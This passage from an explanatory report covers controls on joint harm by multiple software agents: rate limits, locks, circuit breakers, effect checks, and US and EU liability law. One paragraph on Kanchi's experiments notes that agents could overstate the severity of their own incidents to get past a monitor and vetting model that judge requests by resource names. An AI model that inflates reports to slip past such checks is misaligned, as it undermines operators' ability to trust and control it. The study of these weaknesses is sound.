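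Chugh and colleagues propose five layers of software to prevent such failures: verified identities, ordered communication, filters for each agent's messages, shared rules for particular tasks, and institutions that investigate misconduct. Under one version of the second layer, an agent could not begin a reply until the group had agreed whose turn it was. This would slow every conversation, including the many in which nothing would have gone wrong. Chugh and colleagues tested ordered messaging but not the complete design, and they leave open how much overhead the design would add.

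### Controls while agents are running

Operators already have simpler ways to limit joint harm while agents are at work. These controls differ in how much they must observe.

| Control | What it must observe | Harmless acts it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate limits | each agent's own requests | a burst of requests while the others are idle |
| Shared rate limit | the total number of requests | an urgent request after others have used up the total |
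| Lock or reservation | who holds each place, at every moment | an update while a crashed program still holds the lock |
| Circuit breaker | a sign of trouble in the whole system | ordinary activity during the halt |
| Effect check | the state of everything the action might affect | an action whose effects it predicts wrongly |

Separate rate limits are easy to enforce but wasteful. Suppose a database can handle 10,000 queries a minute from 1,000 programs. A limit of ten queries a minute each prevents overload, but if only 100 programs are active, nine tenths of the database's capacity goes unused. The limit also stops working if more programs join and nobody lowers it. A shared limit on total queries avoids both problems, but one program can then use up the whole allowance.

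A lock would prevent the noon outage. Each maintenance program must acquire the lock before taking its server offline, and only one program can hold it at a time. If the holder crashes, the other program waits forever, so engineers often make locks expire. But if program 1 is merely slow, its lock can expire while its server is still offline, and program 2 is then permitted to take the other server offline too.

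Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, lets an operator require that at least one copy of a service stay available. It then refuses any eviction request that would leave none. The rule does not prevent hardware failures, and anyone with permission to delete the copies directly can bypass it.

Circuit breakers respond to the combined result, so they work without identifying which agents caused it. One example is the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash. US exchanges now halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, except late in the day. Because a breaker acts only after trouble has started, it limits harm more than it prevents it. It can even make the trouble worse if traders rush to sell before the halt. Many observers suspected this had happened in January 2016, when China suspended its new market-wide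 breaker after it closed the market early on two of its first four trading days.

An effect check is meant to predict harm. The monitor and the vetting model in Kanchi's experiments do not predict harm, so agents could still overstate the severity of their own incidents. The vetting model's decisions depended mostly on the names of the resources in a request. In a small demonstration, it blocked an action that would have helped the other agent because the request named that agent's incident. The monitor needed no model calls, while the vetting model needed about 10 to 30 per episode, at a median of 0.82 seconds each.

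Kanchi cites two existing systems: Sentinel, which checks the state of the world after an action, and DelegateGuard, which ties a permission to the purpose it was granted for. Kanchi does not test either system and leaves open whether they would work between competing agents. To catch an agent that overstates a severity rating, a check would need the true severity from a source the agent doesn't control.

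Even a perfect prediction about one action can miss joint harm. If two agents each ask to shut down a different one of two servers, simultaneous checks could each correctly find the other server running and approve both requests. An effect check therefore also needs a lock or a reservation, so that it counts approved actions that have not yet finished.

### Liability under present law

When these controls fail, courts decide who pays. Neither American nor European law treats software agents as legal persons, so liability falls on people and companies.

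A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which is possible even if the defendant's action was permitted. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, a defendant can be negligent even if it complied with every relevant statute. If two different companies maintained the two servers, a court might well find that each should have checked the other server first. But if everyone took reasonable care and no stricter form of liability applies, the victims bear the loss.

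Nuisance law can restrict acts that would be harmless alone. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), an English judge restrained two competitors whose fairground organs disturbed a neighbour. He reasoned that when two people each know what the other is doing, and their combined acts are a nuisance, a court can stop both, even if neither act would be a nuisance alone. The knowledge condition matters for software because the companies behind two maintenance programs may know nothing about each other.

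An action can legally count as a cause of harm even if the harm would have happened without it. Each of the three factories made a difference, because the fish would have lived if any one of them had moved, but when a thousand programs overload a database, no single program makes a difference. In an example from the *Restatement*, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two would have been enough, so no one person made a difference, but all three count as causes. Courts may still excuse a contribution that was trivial compared with the others.

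Legal systems divide the compensation among the factories in different ways. Under joint and several liability, the fishers can collect the full 90 from any liable factory, which can then seek contributions from the others. English and German law generally take this approach. Under several liability, each factory owes only its own share, so the fishers receive less than 90 if one is bankrupt. Some American states use one of these rules, and others use a mixture.

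Compensation normally stops at 90 under all of these rules, so courts do not collect the 270 needed to give every factory the full incentive. If the shares are equal and all three factories can pay, each pays 30 and still gains by dumping. But if *a* expects a court to hold it 60 per cent responsible, it expects to pay 54 for a gain of 40, so it moves.

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1980 that negligence law can provide the right incentives even though total damages don't exceed the loss. If the other two factories have taken due care and *a* has not, *a* alone is liable for the whole 90. But this works only if the factories know in advance which one ought to move. A shared cap with a public record makes that clear, because the careless factory is the one that dumped without a place under the cap.

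European law on defective products does not require the victim to prove negligence. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how it could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. A smart-home company could therefore find it harder to defend itself by arguing that its app was safe on its own. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any one of them.

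The directive still leaves out much of the harm that software agents could do together. It covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. Visitors whose only harm was being unable to reach a website at noon would have to rely on a contract or national law.
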